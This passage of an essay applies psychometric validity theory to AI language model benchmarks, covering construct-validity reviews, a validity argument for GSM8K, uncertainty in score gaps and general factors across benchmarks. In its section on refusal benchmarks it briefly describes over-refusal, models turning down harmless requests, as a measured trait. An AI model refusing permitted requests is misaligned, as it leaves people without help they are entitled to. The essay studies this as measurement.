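In 1989, Messick tried to bring measurement and use together by defining validity as a single judgement of how well evidence and theory support the "adequacy and appropriateness of inferences and actions based on test scores". Theorists have argued about the word "actions" ever since.

Cizek's *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* recounts an experiment that shows why someone might want to include consequences in the definition of validity. The example comes from an address by the psychologist Robert Guion. Men and women had to pack golf balls from an assembly line into cartons as fast as they could. When they stood very close to the line, more of the men failed, because their arms were longer on average and they had too little room to move quickly. These failures were a consequence of the test, and they showed that arm length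 was affecting what was meant to be a measure of packing speed.

Cizek accepts the example but thinks such cases are rare. He argues that what a score means is normally a separate question from whether anyone should use it. Suppose a school requires pupils to pass a biology test to graduate. A close match between the test and the curriculum supports the claim that the scores reflect knowledge of biology, but it can't show that the school should withhold diplomas from those who fail. If the requirement persuades more pupils to stay in school, that is a reason to keep it, but it isn't evidence that the test matches the curriculum. Cizek adds that nobody has produced the single overall judgement that Messick's definition requires.

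He would therefore have testers validate the meaning of the scores first. If the evidence for that meaning is good enough, somebody must still justify the proposed use, with evidence about its consequences and costs, the alternatives to testing, and basic fairness.

Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, separate three questions: whether a test measures the attribute, how good the evidence for this is, and whether people are justified in using the test. Saying that a thermometer measures temperature is a different kind of claim from saying that employers may hire people by IQ. An accurate test can still be used unjustly, and using it for a good purpose does not make it more accurate. Borsboom and Wijsen would reserve the word "validity" for the first question, whereas Cizek applies it to the support for an interpretation of test scores. *Whose consensus is it anyway?*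 attributes many of the field's conceptual problems to using the same word for both a factual claim about a test and an evaluation of how its scores are interpreted.

A legal dispute shows how people can agree on the evidence about test scores and still disagree about how an institution should report them. The College Board, which runs the SAT college admission test, used to add a note to scores that students with disabilities had obtained with extra time. In a chapter of the volume edited by Dorans and Cook, S. E. Phillips describes a seven-member panel that considered whether to drop these notes. Two psychometricians on the panel agreed that there was no adequate evidence that the scores were comparable with ordinary ones, and some credible evidence that they weren't, but one voted to keep the notes and the other to drop them. The College Board announced in 2002 that it would stop adding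 them.

Critics usually object that Messick mixes facts with politics. If harmful effects can make an interpretation invalid, a school board might call a test invalid because it dislikes the results. Messick could reply that he counts a harm only if it comes from a flaw in the test. But then the flaw alone makes the interpretation invalid, and the harm is just how somebody found it. Cizek can accept that, as he does for the golf balls. The remaining dispute is partly about what the word "validity" should mean.

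The dispute is partly about a word, but it also has practical consequences, because separating what scores mean from how they are used makes it easy to ignore the effects of testing. A benchmark developer could validate the meaning of the scores, disclaim every use of them and consider the job done. Under Messick's definition, somebody at least has to examine the consequences. Cizek sees the danger and insists that justifying a use deserves the same rigour as validating an interpretation. Borsboom and Wijsen also stress that decisions about people matter, but they treat those decisions as a matter for politics.

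The border between science and politics is less clear than they suggest. Cizek himself says values enter at every stage of testing, for example when a researcher decides which evidence to collect. *Values in Psychometrics* describes the discipline as value-laden and lists four of its values, the first of which is that differences between people are quantitative rather than qualitative. Even Borsboom and Wijsen, a year after calling for a strict border, described how a technical preference can affect schools. PISA's designers select items partly by how well they fit a single dimension, and countries have reportedly changed their curricula in response to PISA results, so pupils may study a narrower curriculum. Cizek's two questions are still different, and I doubt evidence for one can answer the other, but the people who build a test answer parts of both as they build it.

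### Mislevy's account

The measurement theorist Robert Mislevy connects the two views at an earlier point, when a person attempts a test item. In *Test Theory Reconceived*, Mislevy (1994) discusses a mathematics task about six children in a checkers tournament. In a diagram, arrows between the children's names point to the loser of each game. Pupils work out the current standings, then predict who will win when Dana plays Lee and explain why. A newsletter claimed that tasks of this sort measure the ability to understand and apply higher-level concepts. Mislevy replies that they may well provoke interesting mathematical thinking but don't measure anything by themselves.

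Mislevy argues that an answer becomes evidence only in relation to a hypothesis. A pupil's prediction about Dana and Lee might be evidence of how well the pupil reads diagrams, or of how well the pupil gives reasons. Somebody has to decide which to investigate, and their theory of learning determines which hypotheses occur to them. Mislevy also treats some of the variables in test theory as inventions that help people organise what they observe. He compares them, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, to the term "syndrome", which doctors use for symptoms that occur together.

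Inventing a variable doesn't mean that anything goes, because the scores may not show the pattern of correlations that it predicts.

In *Sociocognitive Foundations of Educational Measurement* (2018), Mislevy treated answering a test question as a partly social process. People learn by taking part in activities with shared patterns of language, culture and subject matter, and they use what they have learned in situations that resemble earlier ones. To answer the checkers item, a child uses what she knows about arrows and tournaments, and also her sense of what a teacher wants when a question ends with "explain why you think so". She does the thinking in her head, but she learned how to do it through social practices, including school testing. Her ability score summarises how well what she has learned suits a certain range of situations. The same low score could mean something different for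 a child who has never seen a tournament.

The complaint about politics has little force against this account, because whether a child has come across tournaments is a matter of fact. The account is weaker on what tests do, because it doesn't explain why a score of 60 earns a diploma. A strict realist would also object that a summary can be useful without corresponding to anything that causes the answers.

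The mechanism and practice views can both be true of the same score, since one explains why a test-taker gave certain answers and the other explains what those answers count as. People go wrong when they use one view to settle the other, for example by inferring that a model must reason well because it holds an official record, or that reasoning ability cannot exist because a committee chose the items.

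### One rise in a score

Suppose a benchmark contains 200 reasoning items, and government departments may buy only models that score at least 80%. In January a company's model scores 140, or 70%, and in July its successor scores 168, or 84%. Between the two tests, the benchmark's maintainers replaced a strict grading rule, which rejected correct answers in the wrong format, with a lenient one. When a researcher regrades the January answers under the new rule, the old model scores 152, or 76%.

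On the mechanism view, the old score of 70% was too low, because the strict rule penalised formatting errors as well as bad reasoning. The like-for-like rise is 8 percentage points rather than 14. Even that rise may not reflect better reasoning, since the new model might have seen similar puzzles in training. Unfamiliar puzzles would help to test this.

On the practice view, 70% was the correct result in January because it followed the rules in force at the time, and 84% is the correct result now. The new model therefore qualifies for government contracts. It matters more whether the maintainers treated everyone alike. If a rival scored 78% under the strict rule and nobody has regraded it, its developer has a legitimate complaint, even if the new model reasons better. If the maintainers regrade every model and publish the change, the contest may be fair even if the winner came first because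 the puzzles were familiar to it.

The two views would lead an auditor to look for different things:

| | Mechanism view | Practice view |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Something other than the ability affects the score, such as the format of an answer. | Somebody breaks or misapplies the rules, for example by grading two rivals differently. |
| Fairness | Test-takers with equal ability have the same chance of each score, whatever group they belong to. | Contestants know the rules in advance, receive equal treatment and can appeal. |
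| Evidence | Experiments on how test-takers reach their answers, the fit of a statistical model, and results on unfamiliar tasks. | Published rules, grading records, and observation of who relies on the scores and for what. |

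## What evidence of validity do AI benchmarks offer?

An auditor checking whether a benchmark measures an ability would probably start with the paper that introduced it, because the people who wrote or collected the items should know why they chose them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed such papers for 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*.

They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, most of them from 2018 to 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out most of these. Then 29 experts read the remaining 522 and excluded another 77, for example because the benchmark was an old one with minor changes. For each of the final 445 papers, one expert filled in a questionnaire about what the benchmark was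 meant to measure, where its items came from, how it scored answers and what its authors concluded.

| What the reviewers found in the paper | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Some evidence or argument for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Items taken from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| A comparison with results on a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
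| At least some items drawn at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| An estimate of uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |

These percentages are rough. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The review also gives inconsistent figures for reuse. In its recommendations, 38.2% of benchmarks take items from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which can't be right if 42.6% take them from earlier benchmarks alone.

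Some of the figures also overstate the evidence. Nearly half of the definitions concern things that people define in conflicting ways, such as harmlessness. The 53.4% includes authors who merely suggested that their design captured what users want. The reviewers credited 31.2% of benchmarks with a comparison to a more realistic setting, but in most cases because they considered the benchmark itself realistic. Only 23 entries in the underlying data record an actual comparison.

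More surprisingly, the reviewers judged that the authors' claims stayed within the scope of their own definition in 435 entries and went beyond it in only 18. Benchmark builders therefore seem to overclaim rarely, at least by their own definitions. But a loose definition is easy to stay within, and developers who later quote the score may make bolder claims. The review doesn't cover those claims, or benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

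A benchmark may measure what its authors meant it to measure even if they offer no evidence that it does. This follows from Borsboom's view, which separates whether a test is valid from how good the evidence for its validity is. But a reader who has only the score and the paper can't tell whether such a benchmark is valid.

### How educational testers are supposed to do it

Educational testing has a method for producing this evidence while a test is being built, called evidence-centred design. Mislevy, who wrote about the checkers tournament, developed it with colleagues. *A Brief Introduction to Evidence-Centered Design* (Mislevy, Almond and Lukas, 2003) uses the Graduate Record Examinations, a US test for applicants to graduate school, to explain it. The Educational Testing Service and Cisco Systems are among the organisations that have used versions of it, according to *Implications of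 Evidence Centered Design for Educational Testing* (2006).

Suppose a school wants to know which pupils need extra reading lessons. The test developer starts by asking which ability matters for that decision, perhaps reading comprehension. Next she asks what pupils who understand a text can do that others can't, such as working out a motive that the author never states. She writes passages and questions only after this, so that they let pupils show that ability. She also has to decide how to lay out the questions, which 20 of 100 questions each pupil will get, how to score each answer and how to combine the scores. She should be able to explain how each choice helps her find out who needs the lessons.

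Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *ECBD*, adapted the method for benchmarks. A benchmark's creators fill in a worksheet of 20 questions, and for each design choice they have to describe what they did, justify it and support the justification with evidence. The adaptation isn't always straightforward. A school can print every copy of a test in the same font, but some language models respond badly to certain prompt formats, so giving every model the same prompt may put some at a disadvantage.

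Liu and her colleagues applied the worksheet to three well-known benchmarks, BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM, and found that the benchmarks' creators had often left the capabilities vague and had justified or checked few of their choices. The history of SuperGLUE suggests one reason. Researchers built it because many models already seemed to beat non-expert humans on its predecessor, GLUE. They needed harder items, which is reasonable, but harder items are not necessarily better evidence of language understanding.

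The comparison makes education look slightly better than it should, because it sets Bean's figures on what benchmark builders did against evidence-centred design, which describes how people should build tests. Schimmack complains that nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are, which suggests that psychologists don't always follow their own advice either.

### How general can a benchmark be?

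Many benchmark builders aim to measure abilities that are hard to capture in a set of test items. In the data from Bean's review, about 70% of the entries concern a general capability, such as reasoning, and most of the others concern a specific application. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji and colleagues objected to attempts to measure general capabilities. As Freiesleben and Zezulka summarise the argument in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2026), a benchmark can faithfully represent only a well-specified task. Sorting X-rays into fractures and non-fractures would qualify, but understanding language would not, because nobody can say what a complete set of items would include.

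Freiesleben and Zezulka find it somewhat ironic that researchers now use benchmarks to support claims about general capabilities. The US defence research agency DARPA adopted shared benchmarks in the late 1980s partly because AI researchers kept promising too much, and it wanted results on narrow, concrete problems. Freiesleben and Zezulka would still allow claims about general capabilities, because people use one language model for many jobs, nobody can test it on all of them, and a sound capability score would help users choose a model. But they think such claims need better arguments than they usually get.

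Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace the trouble to a missing step. They borrow a scheme from political science with four levels, which for mathematics would look like this:

- The background concept is everything that people mean by "mathematical reasoning".
- The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which states what an observer should look for and how the observations combine into a measurement.
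- The instrument is the set of items, the answer key and the grading rules.
- The measurements are the scores.

Some researchers argue that benchmark builders often go straight from the background concept to the instrument without explicitly defining the concept. MATH's creators refer to problem-solving ability, while FrontierMath's creators refer to AI's potential contributions to mathematical research, which is quite different. An explicit definition would also settle whether to score correct final answers, correct steps or the absence of pointless steps. A model that reaches the right answers through long and partly faulty arguments would do well on the first measure and badly on the other two.

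Writing the definition down separately also lets more people argue about it. In Wallach's main example, a team wants to measure how much demeaning language a chatbot produces, but the team's list of demeaning patterns omits calling disabled people "inspirational". A disabled reader could spot the gap in a written definition but would probably miss it in grading code. The scheme doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Wallach and her colleagues admit that nobody has a definitive answer, but they say the standard should rise with the stakes.

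### Fitting the evidence to the claim

Readers who see a score in a product announcement can't redesign the benchmark, so Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, start with the claim based on the score and ask what evidence it would need. They point out that a score may be poor evidence of reasoning but still support a more modest claim.

Their main example is GPQA, the benchmark of difficult science questions. Suppose a developer claims only that its model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA tests this directly, so the developer mainly has to show that the items cover the three subjects properly and that the result holds for questions from other sources. If the claim is that the model would do well in a PhD qualifying exam, the developer also needs evidence that GPQA scores correlate with exam results. A claim about general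 reasoning needs all of this and more, including evidence that GPQA scores agree with other tests of reasoning and don't merely reflect a good memory for science. The creators of GPQA showed that experts beat non-experts, even when the non-experts could use Google, which is decent evidence that the questions require specialised knowledge but weaker evidence that they require reasoning.

This approach lets people use a score without agreeing on what it measures. If results on Olympiad problems reliably predict results on textbook linear algebra, a teacher who wants help with linear algebra can rely on the Olympiad results even if psychologists never agree on what "mathematical reasoning" is. But she has no theory for judging when the prediction will stop working.

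Freiesleben and Zezulka supply the most explicit list of assumptions. They write the structure as M ∧ A → I, which means that the measurements M together with the assumptions A must imply the inference I. Their scheme follows Kane's chain of inferences but adds a step for concepts:

- To generalise from the items to similar ones, the items must be independent of the model (nobody trained it on them, for instance), they must be independent draws from one population, and there must be enough of them.
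- To extrapolate to other benchmarks, the results must hold up across related problems and different ways of scoring.
- To draw a conclusion about a concept such as mathematical reasoning, the task must capture what is essential to it, the items must cover its main varieties, and the score must reward success at it.

These conditions are sufficient but not all strictly necessary, so weaker ones are sometimes enough. Freiesleben and Zezulka tell researchers who have poor evidence for a condition to narrow their claim until the remaining evidence supports it.

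### A validity argument for GSM8K

Bean and his colleagues chose GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems from 2021, as their worked example because it is widely used and its creators did many things well. Suppose a developer announces that its model scores 90% on GSM8K and is therefore good at mathematical reasoning. What would have to be true for the score to support that conclusion?

A benchmark's items must require the ability it is meant to measure. GSM8K's creators define its scope fairly clearly, describing the items as problems that need only basic arithmetic and are useful for probing "informal reasoning". They attribute the difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but do not say how much each contributes. Bean and colleagues suggest having people rate how much of each skill every problem demands. A researcher could then check whether models fail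 mostly on the wordy problems or on those with many steps.

For a score to be valid, the model must also reach its correct answers by sound reasoning. A program marks each answer by comparing the model's final number with the answer key. People tested the problems before publication, although some faulty keys may remain. This simple method ignores how the model reached its answer. Suppose a problem asks, "Mia buys 2 pens at £2 each and a ruler for £3. How much does she spend?" The answer is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, but a model that adds up every number in the question also gets 7. Most problems would expose such a crude method, but finding out how often subtler mistakes earn marks requires reading the model's working.

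The creators also gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic mistakes wouldn't count against its reasoning. A developer who leaves the calculator out may get a lower score from a model that reasons equally well. Bean and his colleagues would rather let models answer with an expression, such as 2 × 2 + 3, and have the scoring program calculate the result.

GSM8K offers fairly strong evidence that scores on its problems generalize to similar ones. It is large, its writers worked from varied prompts, and its creators ran models several times and reported how much the scores varied, although reruns don't capture the uncertainty from the choice of problems. There is no list of all school word problems to sample from at random, so "similar" has to mean something like "what these writers would have produced on another day".

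A bigger worry is that the test problems may not be independent of the model. When other researchers wrote a fresh set of similar problems, scores dropped significantly. Bean and his colleagues think contamination is the likely reason, and they may well be right, but scores can also drop because the new items differ subtly from the old ones. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in a photograph, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures. The researchers attributed this mainly to subtle differences in how they had collected the pictures, rather than to years of tuning models to the old ones, because the gap was smaller for newer and better models.

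The developer's claim was about mathematical reasoning, so it is valid only if performance on GSM8K also carries over to other mathematics. "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems", the paper that introduced GSM8K, offers little evidence of this. It compares the benchmark's problems with those in older collections, in quality and scale, but that comparison doesn't show that a high scorer could cope with geometry or find the mistake in a proof. Rewording the problems to see whether the scores hold would help, as would checking whether the models that do best on GSM8K also do best on secondary-school exams.

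Finally, the scores should reflect reasoning rather than something correlated with it. Wallach and colleagues mention evidence that results on mathematics benchmarks sometimes correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data. If a model does better on problems that contain common numbers, its score partly reflects how often it saw those numbers in training. An analysis of errors might have revealed such patterns early, but GSM8K's creators didn't publish one. Other researchers later classified models' errors on GSM8K and used the classifications to improve new models.

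Bean and his colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics questions, but they ask for more clarity when people use it to make claims about logical reasoning. That seems fair. If the developer had said that its model solves most problems of this kind, it would mainly have to rule out contamination. Most of the evidence that the model is "good at mathematical reasoning" would have to come from other studies.

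### How much is a two-point lead worth?

Even the modest claim becomes doubtful when the developer adds that its model is better than a rival's. Suppose model A correctly answers 178 of a benchmark's 198 independent items and model B answers 174, so the developer of A reports a lead of 90% to 88%.

The standard error is about 2.1 percentage points for A's score, similar to the earlier 200-item example, and about 2.3 for B's. If the two models had answered different sets of items, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.1² + 2.3²), or about 3.1 points, so a two-point lead would be very weak evidence that the leading model was better.

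But both models answered the same items, so neither had an easier set. A paired comparison uses this by looking only at the items where one model was right and the other wrong. If A alone was right on 5 items and B alone on 1, the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.2 points, but A's lead rests on just six items. If the models were equally good, each of those six would be like a coin toss, and a split of 5 to 1 or worse, in either direction, would happen about 22% of the time. Even if the models had disagreed on only four items and A had been right on all four, chance alone would produce a sweep by either model one time in eight.

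So no analysis can turn a four-item lead into strong evidence, but pairing helps a lot when there are more items. With 1,980 items and a split of 50 to 10, A would still lead by two points. That lead would be two standard errors in the unpaired calculation, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance, and about five in the paired one.

All this assumes that the items are independent. If ten of them refer to the same table of data, a model that misreads the table may get all ten wrong, and the benchmark provides less information than it would with the same number of independent items. The calculations aren't difficult, which makes it odd that only 16% of the papers in Bean's review report any measure of uncertainty.

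### Do benchmarks need to do more than rank?

Many developers would say that most of this is irrelevant because they use benchmarks to find out which of two models is better. For that purpose, the scores only have to rank the models correctly, just as a bathroom scale that adds 3 kg to everyone's weight still shows which of two people is heavier.

ImageNet provides good evidence that a benchmark can rank models reliably even when their scores don't carry over to other images. On a rebuilt version of ImageNet, models scored lower but their order stayed the same. Other researchers tested 16 models trained on ImageNet on different collections of pictures and found nearly the same order. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that an ImageNet score is a poor guide to how many mistakes a model will make elsewhere, but that the ranking is a fairly good guide to progress in image classification. The ranking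 may be nearly all someone needs to decide whether to adopt a new training technique.

They also describe a less dependable ranking, from the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. Researchers submitted 160 models that used survey data to predict how 15-year-olds were doing, for example their school grades. All the models did badly. When the organisers repeatedly drew new test sets from the same evaluation data, a different model came first more than half the time for grades, and nearly a quarter of the time for a measure of perseverance. A ranking is dependable when the gaps between models are large compared with the sampling error, but the gaps at the top of a leaderboard are often too small.

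It is also unclear how far the lesson of ImageNet applies to language models. The models in that research had mostly learned from the same training pictures. In one study that Freiesleben and Zezulka cite, researchers retrained six learning methods from scratch on a new collection and found similar gains from each, which is evidence about the methods rather than about finished products. Developers of language models, by contrast, choose their own training text. If one has used far more school mathematics than another, the difference can distort the ranking just as contamination can.

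A ranking also has to be a ranking in a particular ability. If model A beats model B on GSM8K by a wide margin, A is probably better at school word problems. To call A the better reasoner, the developer still needs evidence about other abilities, such as reading comprehension and other kinds of mathematics. Scores used only for ranking can meet a lower standard, but the developer still has to establish what they measure. And a school that wants a model to mark homework needs to know how often it will mark a right answer wrong, which the school can't learn from the model's rank.

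## Do benchmarks for different abilities measure different things?

A developer whose model beats a rival on a reasoning benchmark can correctly call it the better reasoner only if the benchmark measures reasoning in particular, rather than something that helps a model on almost any test. Researchers can check this with convergent and discriminant evidence. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks should agree more closely with each other than with rankings on, say, factual knowledge benchmarks. This comparison can mislead, though, because two benchmarks can agree for reasons unrelated to the abilities in their titles.

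### An ability and the way of testing it

Two multiple-choice tests may agree partly because some test-takers are good at multiple choice. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to detect this, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. A researcher measures each of several abilities with each of several methods and puts all the correlations in one table. Suppose she tests many language models on reasoning and on knowledge, once with multiple-choice items and once with written answers that another language model grades. The correlations (invented here) might be:

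| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.45 | | |
| Reasoning, written | 0.70 | 0.25 | |
| Knowledge, written | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The two reasoning tests correlate at 0.70 and the two knowledge tests at 0.65 despite their different formats, which is convergent evidence. Tests of different abilities in the same format correlate at only 0.45 and 0.40, which is discriminant evidence. These correlations are still higher than those between tests that differ in both ability and format (0.30 and 0.25), so format affects scores somewhat. If the two multiple-choice tests had correlated at 0.80 and the two reasoning tests at 0.35, the researcher would have concluded that she had mostly measured how well models answer multiple-choice questions.

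### From correlations to abilities

A set of 48 benchmarks has 1,128 correlations, so researchers use statistical models to summarise them. The usual one is the factor model, which extends the formula "score = λ × ability + error" to several abilities:

x = Λf + e

Here x is the list of one language model's benchmark scores, f is the list of its abilities, called factors, and e is the list of errors. Λ is a table with one λ, called a loading, for each benchmark and ability. With three benchmarks and two abilities, the equation might read:

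- algebra score = 0.8 × reasoning + 0.1 × knowledge + error
- logic score = 0.7 × reasoning + 0.2 × knowledge + error
- history score = 0.1 × reasoning + 0.9 × knowledge + error

If all scores and abilities have variance 1 and the two abilities are uncorrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings on the first ability plus the product of their loadings on the second. Algebra and logic correlate at (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.58, but algebra and history at only (0.8 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.17.

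Researchers have to work in the opposite direction, from correlations to loadings. In an exploratory analysis, they estimate all the loadings from the data and then name each factor after the benchmarks that depend on it. In a confirmatory analysis, they specify in advance which benchmarks depend on which ability and test whether the data fit. Many different sets of loadings can reproduce the same correlations equally well, so in an exploratory analysis a factor's name and its share of the variance depend partly on the analyst's choices.

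The factor model uses total scores, whereas item response theory uses the answers to individual items. The one-parameter version of item response theory has the same form as the Rasch model, so the chance of a correct answer depends only on ability minus difficulty. Suppose model A has an ability of 2 in knowledge and 0 in reasoning, and model B has the reverse. On items of difficulty 0, A gets 88% of the knowledge items and 50% of the reasoning items right, while B gets 50% and 88%. A researcher who assumed a single ability for both benchmarks would have to give A and B the same ability. She would predict a score of about 69% for both models on both benchmarks, and couldn't tell which model would do better on either one. She could if she estimated a separate ability for each benchmark. If separate abilities don't improve her predictions, she has no reason from the answers to think that the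 benchmarks measure different things.

### Reasoning and knowledge in 53 models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's approach and the item response model to 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and 39 for safety (for example bias, privacy and the refusal of harmful requests). The researchers tested 53 language models from 31 families, such as Llama 3 or Gemma 2. The open models had between 0.5 billion and 685 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The benchmarks' creators had described their aims in inconsistent terms, so the researchers chose common labels and grouped the benchmarks under them.

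Desai and colleagues dropped eight benchmarks before the main analysis. On four, the best model scored barely higher than the mid-ranked one, so the ranking meant little. On the other four, three models ranked in a different order than in HELM, an earlier benchmark study, apparently because some models gave good answers in a form that the grading program didn't recognise. Three models are few for such a check. For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, they calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the models rather than their scores.

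Summarisation benchmarks differed from the rest, but among the other capability benchmarks, pairs with the same label agreed as closely on average as pairs with different labels, to two decimal places. Two reasoning benchmarks, for example, did not agree more closely than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, though they should have if these models' reasoning differed much from their knowledge.

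Predictions of individual answers gave much the same result. Desai and colleagues held back a fifth of the answers and predicted them, first using a single ability for both benchmarks in a pair and then using a separate ability for each. They measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Separate abilities raised AUC by an average of 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, and 0.002 for two knowledge benchmarks. Knowledge benchmarks seem to form a fairly tight group, but reasoning benchmarks have no more in common with each other than with knowledge benchmarks.

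Reasoning and knowledge could still be separate abilities. Suppose the algebra, logic and history benchmarks have the same loadings as before, but models with more knowledge also tend to reason better, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two abilities. If the scores still have variance 1, algebra now correlates with logic at about 0.79 and with history at about 0.83. A history quiz would then predict a model's algebra score slightly better than a logic test would, even though algebra depends almost entirely on reasoning. So benchmarks can measure different abilities and still fail to separate them if the available models have both in similar amounts.

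The test conditions may also have made the difference harder to detect. On multiple-choice benchmarks, Desai and colleagues limited replies to five tokens (words or parts of words), so most models had no room to write out their reasoning. When a model has to answer a puzzle immediately, its score may depend more on what it already knows.

### Formats and misleading labels

In a regression on pairs of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues found that a shared format was a better predictor of agreement than a shared ability label. They first distinguished three formats: multiple choice, short answers that a program compares with a key, and answers that a language model grades. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared label. When they only distinguished grading by a language model from everything else, the coefficient for format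 rose to 0.526 and the one for label fell to −0.058.

This looks like the bad version of Campbell and Fiske's table, but the researchers couldn't cross every ability with every format. In this comparison, the only benchmarks graded by language models were safety benchmarks about refusal. They may agree because of how a language model grades them or because they all measure refusal, and the regression can't easily separate these explanations. One refusal benchmark, SGBench-mcq, uses multiple choice, and its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those of the written refusal benchmarks. But that is a single case, and picking one of two options may be a different skill from declining a harmful request. Reasoning benchmarks with written answers graded by a language model would be a better test.

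The evidence on bias is stronger, because several bias benchmarks have separate scores for gender and race. If the scores reflected gender bias and racial bias, two benchmarks' gender scores should agree more closely than one benchmark's gender and race scores. Desai and colleagues found the opposite. The average correlation between gender and race scores within a benchmark was 0.72 higher than the average correlation between different benchmarks' scores for the same type of bias.

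BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, may measure reasoning rather than bias. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. It can choose John, Maria or the correct answer, "not answerable". A model that picks John may be biased, or it may have reasoned badly about the passage. BBQ's accuracy scores correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ also has a separate bias score, but developers more often report accuracy. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ was the only bias benchmark in the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer could therefore improve its published bias result just by making its model reason better.

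In DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as education, age, race and gender, and they lose marks if their predictions differ between groups. The rankings correlated more strongly with knowledge than with bias, but the correlation with knowledge was negative. Models that know more about how incomes differ between groups may do worse.

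Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks were the clearest case of two labels measuring different things. Researchers introduced over-refusal benchmarks to catch models that turn down harmless requests along with harmful ones. Models that scored better on refusal tended to score worse on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42. Modelling separate abilities raised AUC by 0.062 for pairs with one benchmark of each type, compared with 0.021 for two refusal benchmarks and 0.010 for two over-refusal benchmarks. Results on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, agreed far more closely with those in its own group than with results on reasoning, knowledge or comprehension benchmarks.

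So the method doesn't merge all abilities into one. But a single tendency towards caution could produce the same result, since a very cautious model does well on refusal and badly on over-refusal. Desai and colleagues point out that their one-ability formula can't represent an inverse relation, so the gain of 0.062 may come partly from this limitation.

Low agreement between benchmarks that share a label is also ambiguous. Model rankings on benchmarks for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content often agreed weakly, and sometimes not at all. This would be a bad sign if each label stood for a single quantity, but some useful constructs have several parts. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's condition. Doctors use the score even though the signs needn't correlate with each other. A model might likewise be fair about gender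 and unfair about religion. Desai and colleagues therefore don't treat the weak correlations as proof that the safety benchmarks are bad. Like Wallach and colleagues, they want benchmark creators to define explicitly the concept they are measuring.

### One factor behind most scores

The overlap between reasoning and knowledge is consistent with several studies that found a general factor in benchmark scores, somewhat like *g* in people. Burnell and colleagues made the first attempt in 2023, with 29 models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), they found three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The statistical fit was poor, which they attributed to the small sample.

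Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed the test scores of 591 language models and tried to group the tests by the human abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. None of these groupings fitted the data acceptably. Ilić and Gignac settled on one factor common to all the tests and another for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

Kearns analysed a much larger sample, and two 2026 studies used newer models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tracked the general factor over time. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, looked for it in ten popular benchmarks before introducing their own tests.

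| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 | Exploratory factor analysis | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis | 66% of total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Exploratory factor analysis | 72% of shared variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal component analysis | 90% of total variance |
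| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Exploratory factor analysis | 75% of total variance |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Shared variance excludes whatever is peculiar to one test, so 72% of it may be less than 66% of the total. Principal component analysis doesn't separate out this test-specific variance, and some of it can end up in the main component. The choice of tests also matters, since five similar benchmarks will usually produce a stronger general factor than 34 varied ones. Still, all five studies found that models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. In people, according to Krakauer, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance.

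Even in people, a general factor need not reflect a general ability. Krakauer mentions several theories that accept *g* as a statistical regularity but not as a cause. In Godfrey Thomson's theory of 1916, for example, each test draws on many small processes. Scores correlate because different tests use some of the same processes, which doesn't require a single capacity common to all the tests. Ilić and Gignac were similarly careful about their own result, which they thought was better described as "achievement" than "intelligence".

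### How scale can imitate a general ability

Language models have another obvious common cause, because developers decide how large they are and how much text they learn from. Suppose that two skills have nothing in common except that both improve with the scale of training, and that scale supplies 70% of the variance in each:

- first skill = √0.7 × scale + √0.3 × something unique to it
- second skill = √0.7 × scale + √0.3 × something unique to it

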